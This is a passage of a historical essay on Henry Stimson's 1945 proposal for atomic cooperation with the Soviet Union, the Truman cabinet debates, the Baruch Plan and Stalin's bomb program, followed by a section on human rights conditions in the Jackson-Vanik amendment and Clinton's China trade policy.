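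Stimson did not offer to hand over weapon designs. Patterson made a point of telling Truman that the recommendations did not include revealing the secret procedures for producing atomic weapons. But Stimson's wording was easy to misread. In the covering letter he wrote of "sharing in the atomic weapon," and in the memorandum he wanted to invite the Soviets into "the partnership." Readers could easily conclude that he meant to give the bomb away, as some cabinet members did when they discussed the plan later that month.

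The offer would have required a good deal of trust from Moscow. Even after impounding its bombs, the United States would have kept its factories and its knowledge of tested designs, while the Soviet Union would have stopped work before it had a weapon. If the agreement had collapsed, Washington could have resumed production from far ahead. Stimson suggested that the impounded bombs stay in the United States but did not say who would guard them. A suspicious Soviet leader might have seen the plan as a polite way to preserve the American lead.

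The biggest gap in Stimson's September plan was inspection, which he did not mention. When he briefed Truman on 6 June, he had described an international committee with complete power to inspect, and had emphasized that Washington should disclose no secrets until a system of control existed. The omission mattered more because he had also dropped the demand for free speech, and a free press had been his other possible safeguard against secret bomb-making. Under the September plan, Washington would have had no agreed way to learn whether Soviet laboratories had stopped work.

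In *An Earlier 9/11*, Reed contrasts Stimson's "simple trust" with the later principle of "trust but verify," and supposes that Stimson would have thought verification worth trying. The June briefing suggests that Reed is right about this. Stimson's terms also required less trust than Reed's phrase implies, since each side had to match what the other did. Stimson may have intended to leave inspection to the negotiations, where an early demand for it would have done less damage, but he did not tell Truman this.

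Stimson cared most about how Washington delivered the proposal. He wanted it to go directly to Moscow after discussion with London, with British backing but as "peculiarly the proposal of the United States." He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a plan from a group of nations that included many small ones. He also thought they would respond less sincerely if the offer followed a series of open or implied threats. France and China could join after the three main victors had agreed, and the agreement could then become part of the United Nations system.

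Stimson was less firm about the date. He had argued that delay was dangerous, but he recommended making the approach "just as soon as our immediate political considerations make it appropriate." An official who wanted to settle the peace treaties first could have accepted that sentence without changing his plans. Truman told Stimson that "we must take Russia into our confidence," but that also left the timing open.

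### Can trust make a government trustworthy?

In the memorandum's best-known sentence, Stimson wrote that the chief lesson of his long life was that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him." The surest way to make him untrustworthy, he added, was to distrust him and let him see it. *Henry Stimson's Lasting Legacy*, by Kilborne and Giles on the Stimson Center's website, quotes him as calling trust "the best way," which is easier to defend but weaker than what he told Truman.

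Taken literally, "the only way" means that a man cannot become trustworthy unless someone trusts him, but trusting him might still fail. Truman needed to know how likely the offer was to work, and he could not learn that from the maxim.

It also leaves out other ways of getting people to keep their word. A man may honor a contract because he fears a lawsuit or wants more business. Stimson might have replied that such a man is merely careful, and that a trustworthy man keeps his word even when nobody is watching. For atomic control, though, the United States could have managed with a Soviet government that complied because it had more to lose than gain by cheating. That is a strong reason to pair an offer with inspection.

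The second half of the maxim, that open distrust makes a rival worse, is more convincing. A government that sees its allies building a powerful weapon without it has an obvious reason to build one too, whatever it thought of them before. But it doesn't follow that trust will make a rival better. Stalin also knew about the bomb from his spies, so an offer in September would have had to overcome the distrust shown by years of secrecy.

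Stimson's personal experience is weak evidence for a policy toward Stalin. People usually trust those who already seem reliable, so the people Stimson trusted may have behaved well even if his trust did nothing to improve them. His colleagues and clients also had reasons to keep his good opinion that did not apply to Stalin.

Stimson also extended his reasoning about trusting a man to trusting a government. Even if Stalin had come to trust the United States completely, that trust might not have outlived him, as Stimson's own July paper implied. Stimson did not return to this objection in September, although he now wanted an agreement that would last forever.

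He probably meant the maxim seriously, because he had also believed that Japan's treatment would shape its later conduct. In his diary for 24 July, which Wellerstein reproduces, he recorded telling Truman that bombing Kyoto might cause such bitterness that the Japanese would side with the Russians after the war rather than the Americans. But Washington would not be occupying Russia, so it would have had little beyond the offer itself with which to influence Russian conduct.

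The case for offering first does not depend on Stimson's maxim. He hoped that trust would make a rival willing to cooperate, while a costly signal needs only to reveal whether it is willing. If Moscow had rejected the proposal or evaded inspection, Washington would have learned something useful even though Soviet intentions had not changed. The terms limited what Washington would have lost in finding out, since it could have resumed bomb production.

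Historians and participants have disagreed about how the Soviet Union would have responded. Chace thinks the approach Stimson favored might well have produced an agreement that checked the spread of nuclear weapons. But Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, questioned in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953) whether the Soviet government had placed much value on openness and friendliness. He was writing after several years of Cold War, however, and Soviet conduct in those years can't show how Moscow would have answered an early private offer.

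### The exception Stimson made in 1947

Stimson limited the maxim two years later. In his *Foreign Affairs* article "The Challenge to Americans," he added that trusting a man does not always make him trustworthy if he is determined to dupe you. This is a large exception for diplomacy, because a government considering an offer to a rival often does not know whether the rival means to exploit the offer.

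He explained the problem by separating Soviet fears from Soviet hopes. *Stimson on Dangerous States* (Krepon, 2009) quotes a passage in which Stimson wrote that Americans did not yet know how much of Soviet policy came from each. Assuming both were involved, he concluded, "we must disarm the fears and disappoint the hopes." In the 1945 memorandum he had concentrated on the fears. Trust can calm a government that is afraid of attack, but it may encourage one that expects to profit from its rival's weakness.

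Stimson thought the hopes came from a Soviet belief that non-Communist societies were doomed. The newspaper summary *Stimson Talks Frankly About Foreign Affairs* quotes him as writing that Soviet policy therefore "aims to help them die." He proposed showing that the Western countries could stay free, prosperous and stable, and convincing the Russians that they had nothing to fear if they were not aggressive. He called this a middle course and warned against both "strong-armed methods" and a preventive war.

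Stimson wanted to change Soviet expectations by strengthening the West, but he did not return to his July 1945 position and suggest withholding atomic cooperation until Russians had free speech. He still thought the uncontrolled atom could be "only a growing menace to us all," a phrase in the same article that Oppenheimer later quoted. He also did not mean the exception to justify general suspicion. Krepon notes that in his memoir Stimson called cynicism the only deadly sin he knew.

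But according to the newspaper summary, Stimson also said that the Soviet government had become obstructive and unfriendly in the spring of 1945, several months before he proposed the offer. By his own later account, then, Washington would have been making the offer to a government that had already turned against it. An offer in September might still have helped if the Soviets were acting mainly out of fear. If they were hoping for a Western collapse, they might have taken it as a sign of weakness. In 1947 Stimson still did not know which motive was stronger.

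## What Washington offered Moscow in 1945 and 1946

### The cabinet meeting of 21 September

Truman took the atomic question to his cabinet on 21 September 1945, ten days after Stimson's memorandum and on Stimson's last day in office. According to the official notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson told his colleagues that they had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away." The notes give most speakers only a line or two, and they do not show him describing the exchange at the center of his memorandum, in which all three powers would stop work on the bomb. If he left it out, the cabinet was debating something other than his proposal.

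Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, agreed with Stimson and saw no alternative. Fred Vinson, the secretary of the treasury, led the opposition. He said that if Washington gave away this information, it should, to be consistent, give away information on every other weapon too, and it might get nothing in return. He recalled how the country had scrapped its navy and then ignored the danger until Japan attacked. Attorney General Tom Clark agreed with Vinson and wanted to "continue to carry a big stick."

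Vinson had a good argument against a gift, but Stimson wasn't proposing one, since his plan required Moscow to match each American step. Truman then pointed out that the government was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge, not of giving away industrial knowledge. The confusion continued even so, and Clinton Anderson, the secretary of agriculture, who spoke later, still thought the United States should keep the secret of the bomb.

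Stimson had more support than one would guess from later policy. Six of the 17 others who spoke simply agreed with him. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, also argued for his side, asking whether to follow "the line of bitterness or the broad line of peace." Only Vinson, Clark and Anderson clearly opposed him. Julius Krug, who ran war production, agreed with Stimson but wanted to put off any decision for six months to let people cool off, and two others backed the delay. Stimson thought a late approach might be useless, so to him the delay was close to a refusal.

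Nobody in the notes mentioned Soviet political freedoms. Leo Crowley, who managed foreign economic aid, came closest to linkage when he said the government could not separate the bomb from industrial development, international cooperation and economic exchange. John Snyder, who ran the conversion to a peacetime economy, favored more study but thought the question might help Washington find out how far it could depend on other nations. A costly signal rests on the same reasoning, though Snyder did not say what Washington should offer.

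Press reports made the proposal sound much more generous than it was. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* relayed a New York Times report that the cabinet had considered a plan by Wallace to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia in return for a perpetual obligation not to use the bomb against Russia's current allies. According to Time's *Armaments*, Wallace and others wanted to make the bomb available to the United Nations. Neither version included a halt in bomb production.

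The mistake mattered because many Americans already believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let anyone who had it build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that scientists worked hard to correct this idea but had little success, and that Groves and other opponents of international control kept repeating it. Truman could have defended a mutual halt to the public, but hardly a decision to give Stalin the bomb.

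### Acheson, Forrestal and Bush put their views in writing

Truman asked those present for written opinions. Acheson's opinion improved on Stimson's plan. According to *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), an archive's summary of the memorandum, he argued that secrecy was futile and dangerous because other countries already knew the theory and there would be no defense once they built the weapon. He warned that Moscow might react badly to joint development by the United States, Britain and Canada. He recommended a gradual exchange of scientific information, then a mutual renunciation of further weapons work "with adequate inspection." Other countries could join over time.

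Acheson kept the approach to Moscow and added the safeguard that Stimson had left out. He also wanted Washington to reveal nothing substantial beyond what it had already published, which answered Vinson's complaint. But he advised Truman to explain the policy to Congress while starting the talks, which would make the approach less private than the one Stimson had in mind.

James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, had promised the cabinet a memorandum. His letter, summarized in *Pages 67-68* of the same files, urged Truman to wait or, failing that, to take the issue to the UN Security Council. Clark's letter, in *Pages 56-57*, opposed sharing information with Russia and suggested that Congress take up the question. At a meeting on 10 October, according to the State Department minutes, Forrestal asked whether the United States was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper." That was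 a fair question about Stimson's memorandum, but less fair about Acheson's.

In a letter summarized in *Pages 65-66*, Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, regretted that Washington had not approached friendly nations immediately after using the bomb. He proposed that scientists from the three main powers meet to explore technical controls and mutual inspection before a larger conference. Patterson supported Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* and added that the scientists believed an atomic war might end civilization.

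Vannevar Bush offered the most practical answer to Forrestal. Under his three-stage plan of November 1945, as Zaidi and Dafoe summarize it, countries would first share basic scientific information, then accept inspections and reveal their atomic facilities and resources, and finally transfer resources and materials. Washington could stop after any stage if Moscow failed to do its part, so it would never have to rely on written promises alone. The plan looked riskier to Moscow, which would have to reveal where its facilities were while the United States still had bombs.

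### From a private approach to a public one

Truman's message to Congress of 3 October, which the Truman Library (1945) reproduces, adopted much of Stimson's reasoning. Truman said that the essential theory was already widely known and that foreign research could catch up. He warned of a "desperate armament race" and echoed Stimson's phrase in saying that the world could no longer rely on "the slow progress of time." He wanted international arrangements leading, if possible, to a renunciation of the bomb, and he did not want to wait for the United Nations to be ready. Time magazine wrote that the message had moved the debate beyond the unreal question of whether to share the secret or keep it.

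But in the message, Truman called domestic legislation "the first and most urgent step." He proposed talks with Britain and Canada and "then with other nations," and he never named the Soviet Union. Stimson had also wanted to consult London first, but only as a step toward a direct American offer to Moscow. Truman's plan publicly placed Stalin behind the countries that already shared the project. Moscow was evidently paying attention, since a Soviet news digest in the Wilson Center's archive covers Truman's statement of 8 October that Washington would not share production methods.

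Byrnes regretted even this much publicity. At the 10 October meeting, according to the State Department minutes, he predicted that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, would cite Truman's message and ask to discuss control of the bomb. He had also told Edward Stettinius, his predecessor as secretary of state, to remove every reference to the bomb from a speech in London. Byrnes was trying to avoid the discussion that Stimson had wanted to start with the Soviets.

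Two weeks later Byrnes gave colleagues a more serious reason for his caution. According to the State Department minutes of 23 October, Oppenheimer had told him that Washington should have approached Stalin a month earlier. Byrnes replied that any cooperation depended on free inspection at all times. American representatives had trouble getting around even in Romania and Bulgaria, and he expected conditions in the Soviet Union to be much worse. By Byrnes's account, Oppenheimer finally admitted that the situation was pretty bad.

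Byrnes's position was close to Stimson's July argument that a closed state makes an unsafe partner. But Stimson had wanted to use the bomb as leverage to open the Soviet Union, while Byrnes took Soviet secrecy as a reason to wait. Patterson still defended Stimson's September memorandum, telling Byrnes that it relied on goodwill and a "right of visitation." Patterson had added the right of visitation himself, so he was already trying to fix the plan he was defending.

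In Washington on 15 November 1945, Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King jointly offered to exchange basic scientific information with any country that would do the same. They would share detailed knowledge of the industrial uses of atomic energy only once there were enforceable safeguards against military use. A UN commission would work out the arrangements in stages, and each stage would have to succeed before the next began.

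Like Stimson's plan, the declaration relied on reciprocity within the atomic issue, and its stages limited the damage if Moscow cheated. But it offered no early halt in American bomb production, and the three wartime atomic partners had agreed on it without Moscow. Stimson had thought that excluding the Soviets from this partnership would drive an arms race.

Byrnes took the proposal to the foreign ministers' meeting in Moscow in mid-December. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets placed atomic energy last on a long agenda and then surprised him by accepting a UN commission. But they insisted that it answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto, on security matters. The American position was disorganized. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Byrnes first omitted key passages about the stages, which upset Truman, and had to put them back.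 Cabinet notes at the Truman Library from the weeks before the trip record Truman saying that he did not know how many bombs the country had.

Soviet agreement in Moscow was a friendly step, but it was weak evidence of Soviet intentions. Joining a commission it could block required no sacrifice, so a government that planned to cheat could have agreed just as easily.

### The order of steps in the Baruch Plan

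The American offer became a detailed plan in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the new UN commission. He proposed an international authority over atomic energy, set up in steps. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the first step was a survey of Soviet resources, with no matching American disclosure at that point. The United States would give up its bombs last and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), only when the authority could ensure that no other state could build one. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Department of Energy notes that the officials who drafted an earlier version under Acheson had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

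Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and only then consider how to enforce the ban. He also refused any limit on the veto. Each government was asking the other to take the largest risk first. The Soviet plan would have required Washington to give up its bombs before anyone could check Soviet laboratories, and the American plan would have required Moscow to reveal its resources while American factories kept making bombs.

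In a criticism quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, Wallace said that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium and thorium. Washington, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. By the logic of Kydd's model, this was a poor first step, because it was so dangerous that even a benign government might have refused it. Gromyko's demand that Washington disarm before inspection had the same flaw.

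Neither side changed its position much over the next six months. The commission approved the plan on 31 December with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the approval meaningless.

### Neither of Stimson's positions was tried

Washington never asked Moscow for political reform in return for atomic cooperation. Its demands in 1946 concerned only atomic matters, namely inspection, ownership of facilities and penalties, so the failure to agree on them did not test Stimson's July 1945 idea of trading cooperation for reform.

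Washington also did not make the early, direct offer Stimson recommended in September. Byrnes raised the subject in Moscow three months later, after Truman had announced the policy to Congress and the plan had become a joint proposal of three governments. The proposal then went to a commission of twelve countries, the kind of large group Stimson had warned against.

Byrnes's idea that the bomb in the background would help him win a good peace came closest to being tested in 1945. He had that advantage at the London meeting of foreign ministers, but the meeting broke up on 2 October without agreement on the treaties. This single failure has many possible causes, including disputes over Romania and Bulgaria, but it gives no support to the hope that silence about the bomb would make Moscow more accommodating.

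Some historians fault Truman for conceding too much. John Lewis Gaddis, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, argued that Truman lost a bargaining advantage when he committed the United States to international control in late 1945 without getting anything in return. That would be a serious loss if Moscow had been willing to make concessions for such a commitment, but Stalin's decisions in August 1945 make this willingness doubtful.

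### What Soviet records show about Stalin

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and three weeks before Stimson's memorandum, Stalin signed an order to build the bomb. The Wilson Center's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945) gives the full text. The order created a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, head of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, to supervise research, uranium mining, industry and "the development and production of an atomic bomb." The committee was also to look for uranium abroad, including in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Stalin paid for the work through a special budget item, barred other agencies from asking about it without permission, and told Beria to organize more foreign spying.

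Stimson had suspected that the Soviets might already have started their program, and he was right. His offer came too late to prevent it and would have had to persuade Stalin to suspend work he had just made a national priority. Because the program was already under way, an offer that revealed no technical details could not have sped it up much, which weakens one argument against making the offer. Talks that leaked such details could have helped the Soviets more. Zaidi and Dafoe note that in 1946 Soviet scientists were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor, and that even the official American report published in August 1945 had helped them.

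Stalin's reasons are harder to establish. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's description, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, by the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, portrays him as sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against Russia and defeat socialism. Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on the book, write that he did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, because he thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. These accounts are compatible if he expected American threats but thought he could withstand them. They also suggest that reassurance would have had a limited effect, because he would have doubted the offer and was less afraid of an arms race than Stimson was.

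In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and Molotov about the negotiations in late 1946. In October, a Soviet scientific adviser had complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November, Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for the same reason, and suggested adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved two days later.

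On paper this was a real concession. But Molotov recommended it as a reply to American criticism, and Holloway cautions that the cables do not show that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He thinks Stalin wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticize the Baruch Plan while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative. A private remark supports this reading. According to the Department of Energy, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946 that his government wanted freedom to follow its own policies without outside control.

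Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He added, in the passage Holloway quotes, that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." Historians often cite the first remark as evidence that control was hopeless. We can't tell from Gromyko's recollection whether this belief about Truman was Stalin's reason for refusing or only a justification for building a bomb he wanted anyway. If it was his reason, an American offer to give up atomic weapons would have addressed it directly.

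### The case for a missed chance

Historians who emphasize American responsibility begin their account well before September 1945. Bernstein shows that Roosevelt chose to exclude the Soviet Union and stuck to that choice. In 1944 Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had learned of the atomic project, pressed Roosevelt to approach Moscow. Roosevelt said the problem "worried him to death" and left Frankfurter believing he agreed. Yet that June he made a deal with Churchill to control the supply of uranium and thorium, which in effect shut Moscow out. Bernstein quotes the historian Martin Sherwin's judgment that, if Roosevelt was really so worried, "he took no action to remove the potential danger."

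Bernstein argues that Truman inherited this policy, did not want to abandon it, and could not easily have done so. Skorobogatov, reviewing Craig and Radchenko, notes that they too trace the first signs of the split to August 1943, when Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the project from Moscow. By September 1945 the two allies had excluded the Soviets for two years, and Stalin knew this through his spies. So the best time for a trust-first offer may have been before Stimson proposed one, when no government had a bomb and Washington could have approached Moscow as an ally about a problem they would both face.

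This is strong evidence that Washington never seriously tried to win Soviet trust. It is much weaker evidence that trying would have worked, because it comes almost entirely from American archives. In *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), the political scientist Deborah Larson argued that suspicion kept the two governments from reaching agreements during the Cold War. She counted an opportunity as missed only if both sides would have preferred some possible agreement to none. To meet that standard for 1945, historians would need to identify such an agreement and show that Stalin would have accepted it.

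Truman would also have had to accept them and win Congress's support. Craig and Radchenko think he was willing at first to consider cooperation but found it politically suicidal, especially once the public learned of Soviet atomic spies. They doubt that better diplomacy would have helped. According to the Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, they think the obstacles would have been insurmountable even if Roosevelt had lived. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as less conflict over Europe and Asia, or Stalin's death in the fall of 1945.

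Their strongest argument is that any inspection system thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where Soviet facilities were, and so what to bomb. A Soviet leader who wanted only security could have refused for that reason. But the same argument makes it risky to infer from Soviet refusals in 1946 that Stalin was determined to have the bomb whatever Washington did.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

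The order of 20 August is weak evidence of whether Stalin was frightened or ambitious, because Hiroshima gave him ample reason to start a crash program in either case, and he would probably have given the order either way. Suppose the two were equally likely beforehand, and that an ambitious Stalin would certainly have started the program while a frightened one would have done so 95 percent of the time. The order then raises the chance that he was ambitious only from 50 to 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result.

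Soviet records of what Stalin planned to do if Washington offered a mutual halt would be far more useful. An instruction to explore such an offer, or to slow the program during talks, would support the missed-chance view, while an instruction to accept in public and keep building in secret would show that trust would have failed. The cables Holloway discusses come from a year later, after the Baruch Plan had given Moscow new reasons for suspicion, so they don't show how Stalin would have reacted in September 1945.

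If Soviet work on the bomb had slowed after the friendly meeting in Moscow in December 1945, that would suggest that Stalin's effort depended partly on American behavior. The Department of Energy's history instead describes a crash effort that continued. This counts only somewhat against the view that Washington missed a chance for cooperation, because the United States kept making bombs throughout and so gave Stalin little reason to slow down.

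Washington could have tested Soviet interest in atomic control better with a smaller offer. It could have paused bomb production for a few months and proposed that each side inspect one of the other's uranium mines or laboratories. Washington would have risked little, and a Soviet government interested in control could have accepted without exposing its whole program. A refusal would therefore have revealed much more about Soviet intentions than the rejection of the Baruch Plan did.

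Judging by the Soviet evidence, Stalin would probably have rejected a halt on Stimson's terms, which preserved the American lead. The evidence does not show whether an early approach would have made him easier to deal with once he had the bomb, and American secrecy in the fall of 1945 kept anyone from finding out. Stimson cared more about this question than about the date of the first Soviet test.

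## Human rights conditions on trade and science with Moscow and Beijing

Soviet and Chinese leaders after Stalin have faced American conditions on how they treat their own people. Congress tied Soviet trade to free emigration in 1974, and President Bill Clinton tied Chinese trade to human rights in 1993. Since 2011 Congress has also restricted NASA's dealings with China, partly on human rights grounds. These conditions required far less than the one Stimson considered in July 1945, a demand for free speech that was never put to Stalin.

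### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

In October 1972 Washington and Moscow signed a trade agreement that would give Soviet goods most-favored-nation status, meaning the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. The Soviet government had recently put a heavy tax on educated people who wanted to emigrate, many of them Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik sponsored an amendment to deny this trade status and US government credits to countries with "nonmarket" economies unless they let their people leave freely. Pregelj (2005), in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, describes the amendment as a direct reaction to the Soviet restrictions, although Congress applied it to all nonmarket economies.

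Moscow badly wanted the credits. By mid-1974, the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, had approved 16 loans to the Soviet Union worth $469 million, according to a Senate Finance Committee hearing (1974). A third of the money was for a truck plant on the Kama River. According to the encyclopedia article *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, the Soviets hoped for up to $40 billion.

Secretary of State Henry Kissinger opposed the amendment. According to JTA's *Kissinger; Dire Consequences if Congress Erects Trade Barriers Against USSR* (1974), he warned in March 1974 that it could destroy détente, the easing of tension between the two powers, and make nuclear war more likely. He thought private requests worked better, and told the Senate Finance Committee that emigration had risen from 400 people in 1968 to about 33,500 in 1973 while the administration raised the matter quietly. In a later defense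 on the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Kissinger* page, he added that officials had also submitted several hundred hardship cases, with some success, and had never used the emigration figures for political purposes.

Moscow suspended the emigration tax in 1973, and Kissinger credited quiet diplomacy for that too. But Jackson had already proposed his amendment, so the threat of a public penalty may have helped. Kissinger's case is stronger for the years before 1973, because most of the rise in emigration came before Congress applied pressure.

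Kissinger accepted linking trade to Soviet conduct abroad but objected to linking it to Soviet internal affairs. He told the senators that the United States had "a right, indeed it has a duty, to ask for reciprocity," and that it had refused to begin trade talks until the Soviet Union showed more restraint abroad. He also hoped that trade would give Moscow a continuing reason to behave well. But he said he knew of very few cases in which one country had made another's domestic conduct part of a quid pro quo. According to JTA's *Jackson Raps Kissinger's Defense of MFN Status for the Soviet Union*, he thought Moscow should get normal trade status without a "transformation of the Soviet system."

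Kissinger's kind of linkage was easier for Moscow to accept, because a government can moderate its foreign policy without admitting that it mistreats its citizens. It is less clear that this linkage achieved much. Kissinger did not tell the committee where the Soviets had shown restraint, and he conceded that they kept military spending high whether or not they had much trade.

### Moscow rejects the bargain

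Kissinger spent much of 1974 looking for terms that both Jackson and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, could accept. Gromyko would not sign an agreement about emigration, but he was willing to describe Soviet practice, which would let Moscow allow more emigration while denying that it had promised Washington anything. He said that anyone could leave except people with security clearances, that officials would not punish those who applied, and that the tax would stay suspended. Kissinger passed this on in a letter to Jackson, and the senators agreed to let the president waive the amendment for 18 months and then for a year at a time.

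This arrangement depended on discretion, but Jackson published the correspondence on 18 October 1974. Kissinger had written that emigration would "begin to rise promptly from the 1973 level," as quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library. In his reply, Jackson added interpretations that, Kissinger later testified, no Soviet official had given him. Gromyko objected in a private letter on 26 October. The Soviet news agency TASS published that letter in December, while Congress was completing the trade bill, and the State Department (1974) had to state that there was no agreement on numbers.

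Congress was also about to limit new Export-Import Bank credits for the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, raised this with Kissinger over breakfast on 18 December. Dobrynin (1974) noted in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* that the limit came to $75 million a year, which he called next to nothing for two such large countries. The bank had approved its earlier loans in about 14 months, so the new limit allowed lending at less than a fifth of the previous pace. By Dobrynin's account, Kissinger had not known about the limit, shouted at an aide over the telephone and then urged President Gerald Ford to threaten a veto.

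Ford signed the trade bill on 3 January 1975. A week later Moscow informed Washington that it would not put the 1972 agreement into force. At a news conference printed in *The Department of State Bulletin* (1975), Kissinger said Moscow objected that the agreement had promised to remove trade discrimination unconditionally and that the new law interfered in Soviet domestic affairs. Moscow also said it would repudiate any American statement that it had given assurances about emigration. The law required the president to report such assurances before he could waive the amendment.

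Kissinger thought the Soviets had weighed the gains from trade against the intrusion and "drew the balance sheet." Congress had made compliance more humiliating by making it public, and had reduced the reward by limiting credits. Moscow might have put up with the publicity for several billion dollars in credits, so its rejection is weaker evidence against human rights conditions than it first appears. But money was not the only problem, because Gromyko had protested about the published letters before Congress settled on the credit limit.

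The refusal also hurt the United States. Moscow had agreed to pay most of its wartime lend-lease debts only if it received normal trade status, so it could now stop paying. Other countries were also willing to sell. The CIA's *Soviet Union Eastern Europe* (1975) noted on 16 January that an unofficial Soviet spokesman was already suggesting that British firms might fill orders meant for American ones. In a speech reported by JTA, Kissinger later complained that other industrial countries had supplied credit and technology with less concern for restraining Soviet conduct.

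Jackson drew the opposite lesson, calling the rejection an "egregious Soviet breach of good faith" and arguing that weakening the law would reward it, according to JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*.

### Did the law help people leave?

The table's figures come from the Reagan Library for 1970 to 1975, JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* for 1977 to 1980, and *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* for the last two years. Counts differ somewhat between sources.

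| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 |
| 1971 | 14.3 |
| 1972 | 31.3 |
| 1973 | 34.8 |
| 1974 | 20.2 |
| 1975 | 13.2 |
| 1977 | 16.7 |
| 1978 | nearly 29 |
| 1979 | 51.3 |
| 1980 | under 22 |
| 1990 | 213.0 |
| 1991 | 179.7 |

Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union was already falling in 1974, before the Jackson-Vanik amendment became law. The long public dispute and Washington's failure to deliver the trade status it had promised in 1972 may have contributed. Kissinger admitted he could only speculate about the cause, since fewer people may simply have applied.

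The law's defenders say it did little damage even at first. The Forward's *‘American Concern’ Enabled Exodus* puts average emigration at 20,516 people a year from 1971 to 1974 and 18,271 a year from 1975 to 1978, and calls this a slight drop. But the Reagan Library's yearly figures average about 25,000 for the earlier period, which makes the drop more than a quarter.

Their better argument concerns 1979, when more Jews left than in any year of Kissinger's quiet diplomacy. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* holds that emigration rose sharply whenever Moscow wanted trade and other benefits from the United States, first in 1978 and 1979 and again from 1989 to 1991. The Forward's *How Kissinger Saved the Jews* links the 1979 peak to a disastrous Soviet wheat harvest, which fits this account, because a government short of grain had reason to please Washington. If so, the amendment worked as a standing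 offer. Moscow had refused to sign anything in 1975, but it could let more Jews leave whenever it needed something and restrict emigration again afterward.

Kissinger's theory explains the same numbers nearly as well. He expected emigration to rise when relations improved and fall when they got worse, and it did fall sharply in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though the law was the same as in 1979. The Soviet Union let out more than 51,000 people in 1979 and did not get normal trade status for it, so the promised reward can't have been the only reason it let them leave.

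About a million Soviet Jews have moved to Israel since 1974, but many of them left when Gorbachev was loosening controls of every kind, so the periods of highest emigration are the hardest to credit to the amendment. The Carnegie Council attributes the later thaw to Gorbachev and his government's compliance with international rules on emigration. The amendment probably reduced emigration at first and later gave Moscow an extra reason to allow it, though nobody can say how large either effect was.

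The law also stayed in force long after the problem had ended. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union*, President Barack Obama repealed it for Russia only in December 2012, 21 years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia had received temporary normal tariffs in the meantime, but a government deciding whether to meet an American condition could reasonably ask how soon Congress would lift the condition after it complied.

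### Clinton's conditions for China

The Jackson-Vanik amendment also covered China, whose normal trade status the president had to renew each year. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, many members of Congress wanted to use this renewal to press for human rights. Clinton had accused President George H. W. Bush of "coddling" Beijing, and in May 1993 he made the following year's renewal depend on "whether China makes significant progress" (Clinton 1993, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

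Much more trade was at stake than in the Soviet case. The Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Confusion in U.S. China Policy* estimates trade between the two countries at $40 billion in 1993, including $8.7 billion in American exports. China already had normal trade status, so Clinton was threatening to take away a benefit that firms in both countries relied on.

Clinton's executive order, published as the White House's *Conditions for Renewal of Most Favored Nation Status* (1993), barred the secretary of state from recommending renewal unless China met two requirements. The secretary also had to judge whether China had made "overall, significant progress" in five other areas. The order left disputes over weapons exports and unfair trade to other measures. The right-hand column below gives the results Clinton announced on 26 May 1994, taken from the White House's *President Clinton Press Conference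 on Human Rights in China, 1994* (1994).

| Condition | Type | What Clinton reported |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal would promote free emigration | Required | China had resolved all outstanding cases |
| Compliance with a 1992 agreement on prison labor | Required | A new memorandum set deadlines for looking into disputes |
| Steps toward adhering to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Progress | China had explicitly endorsed it |
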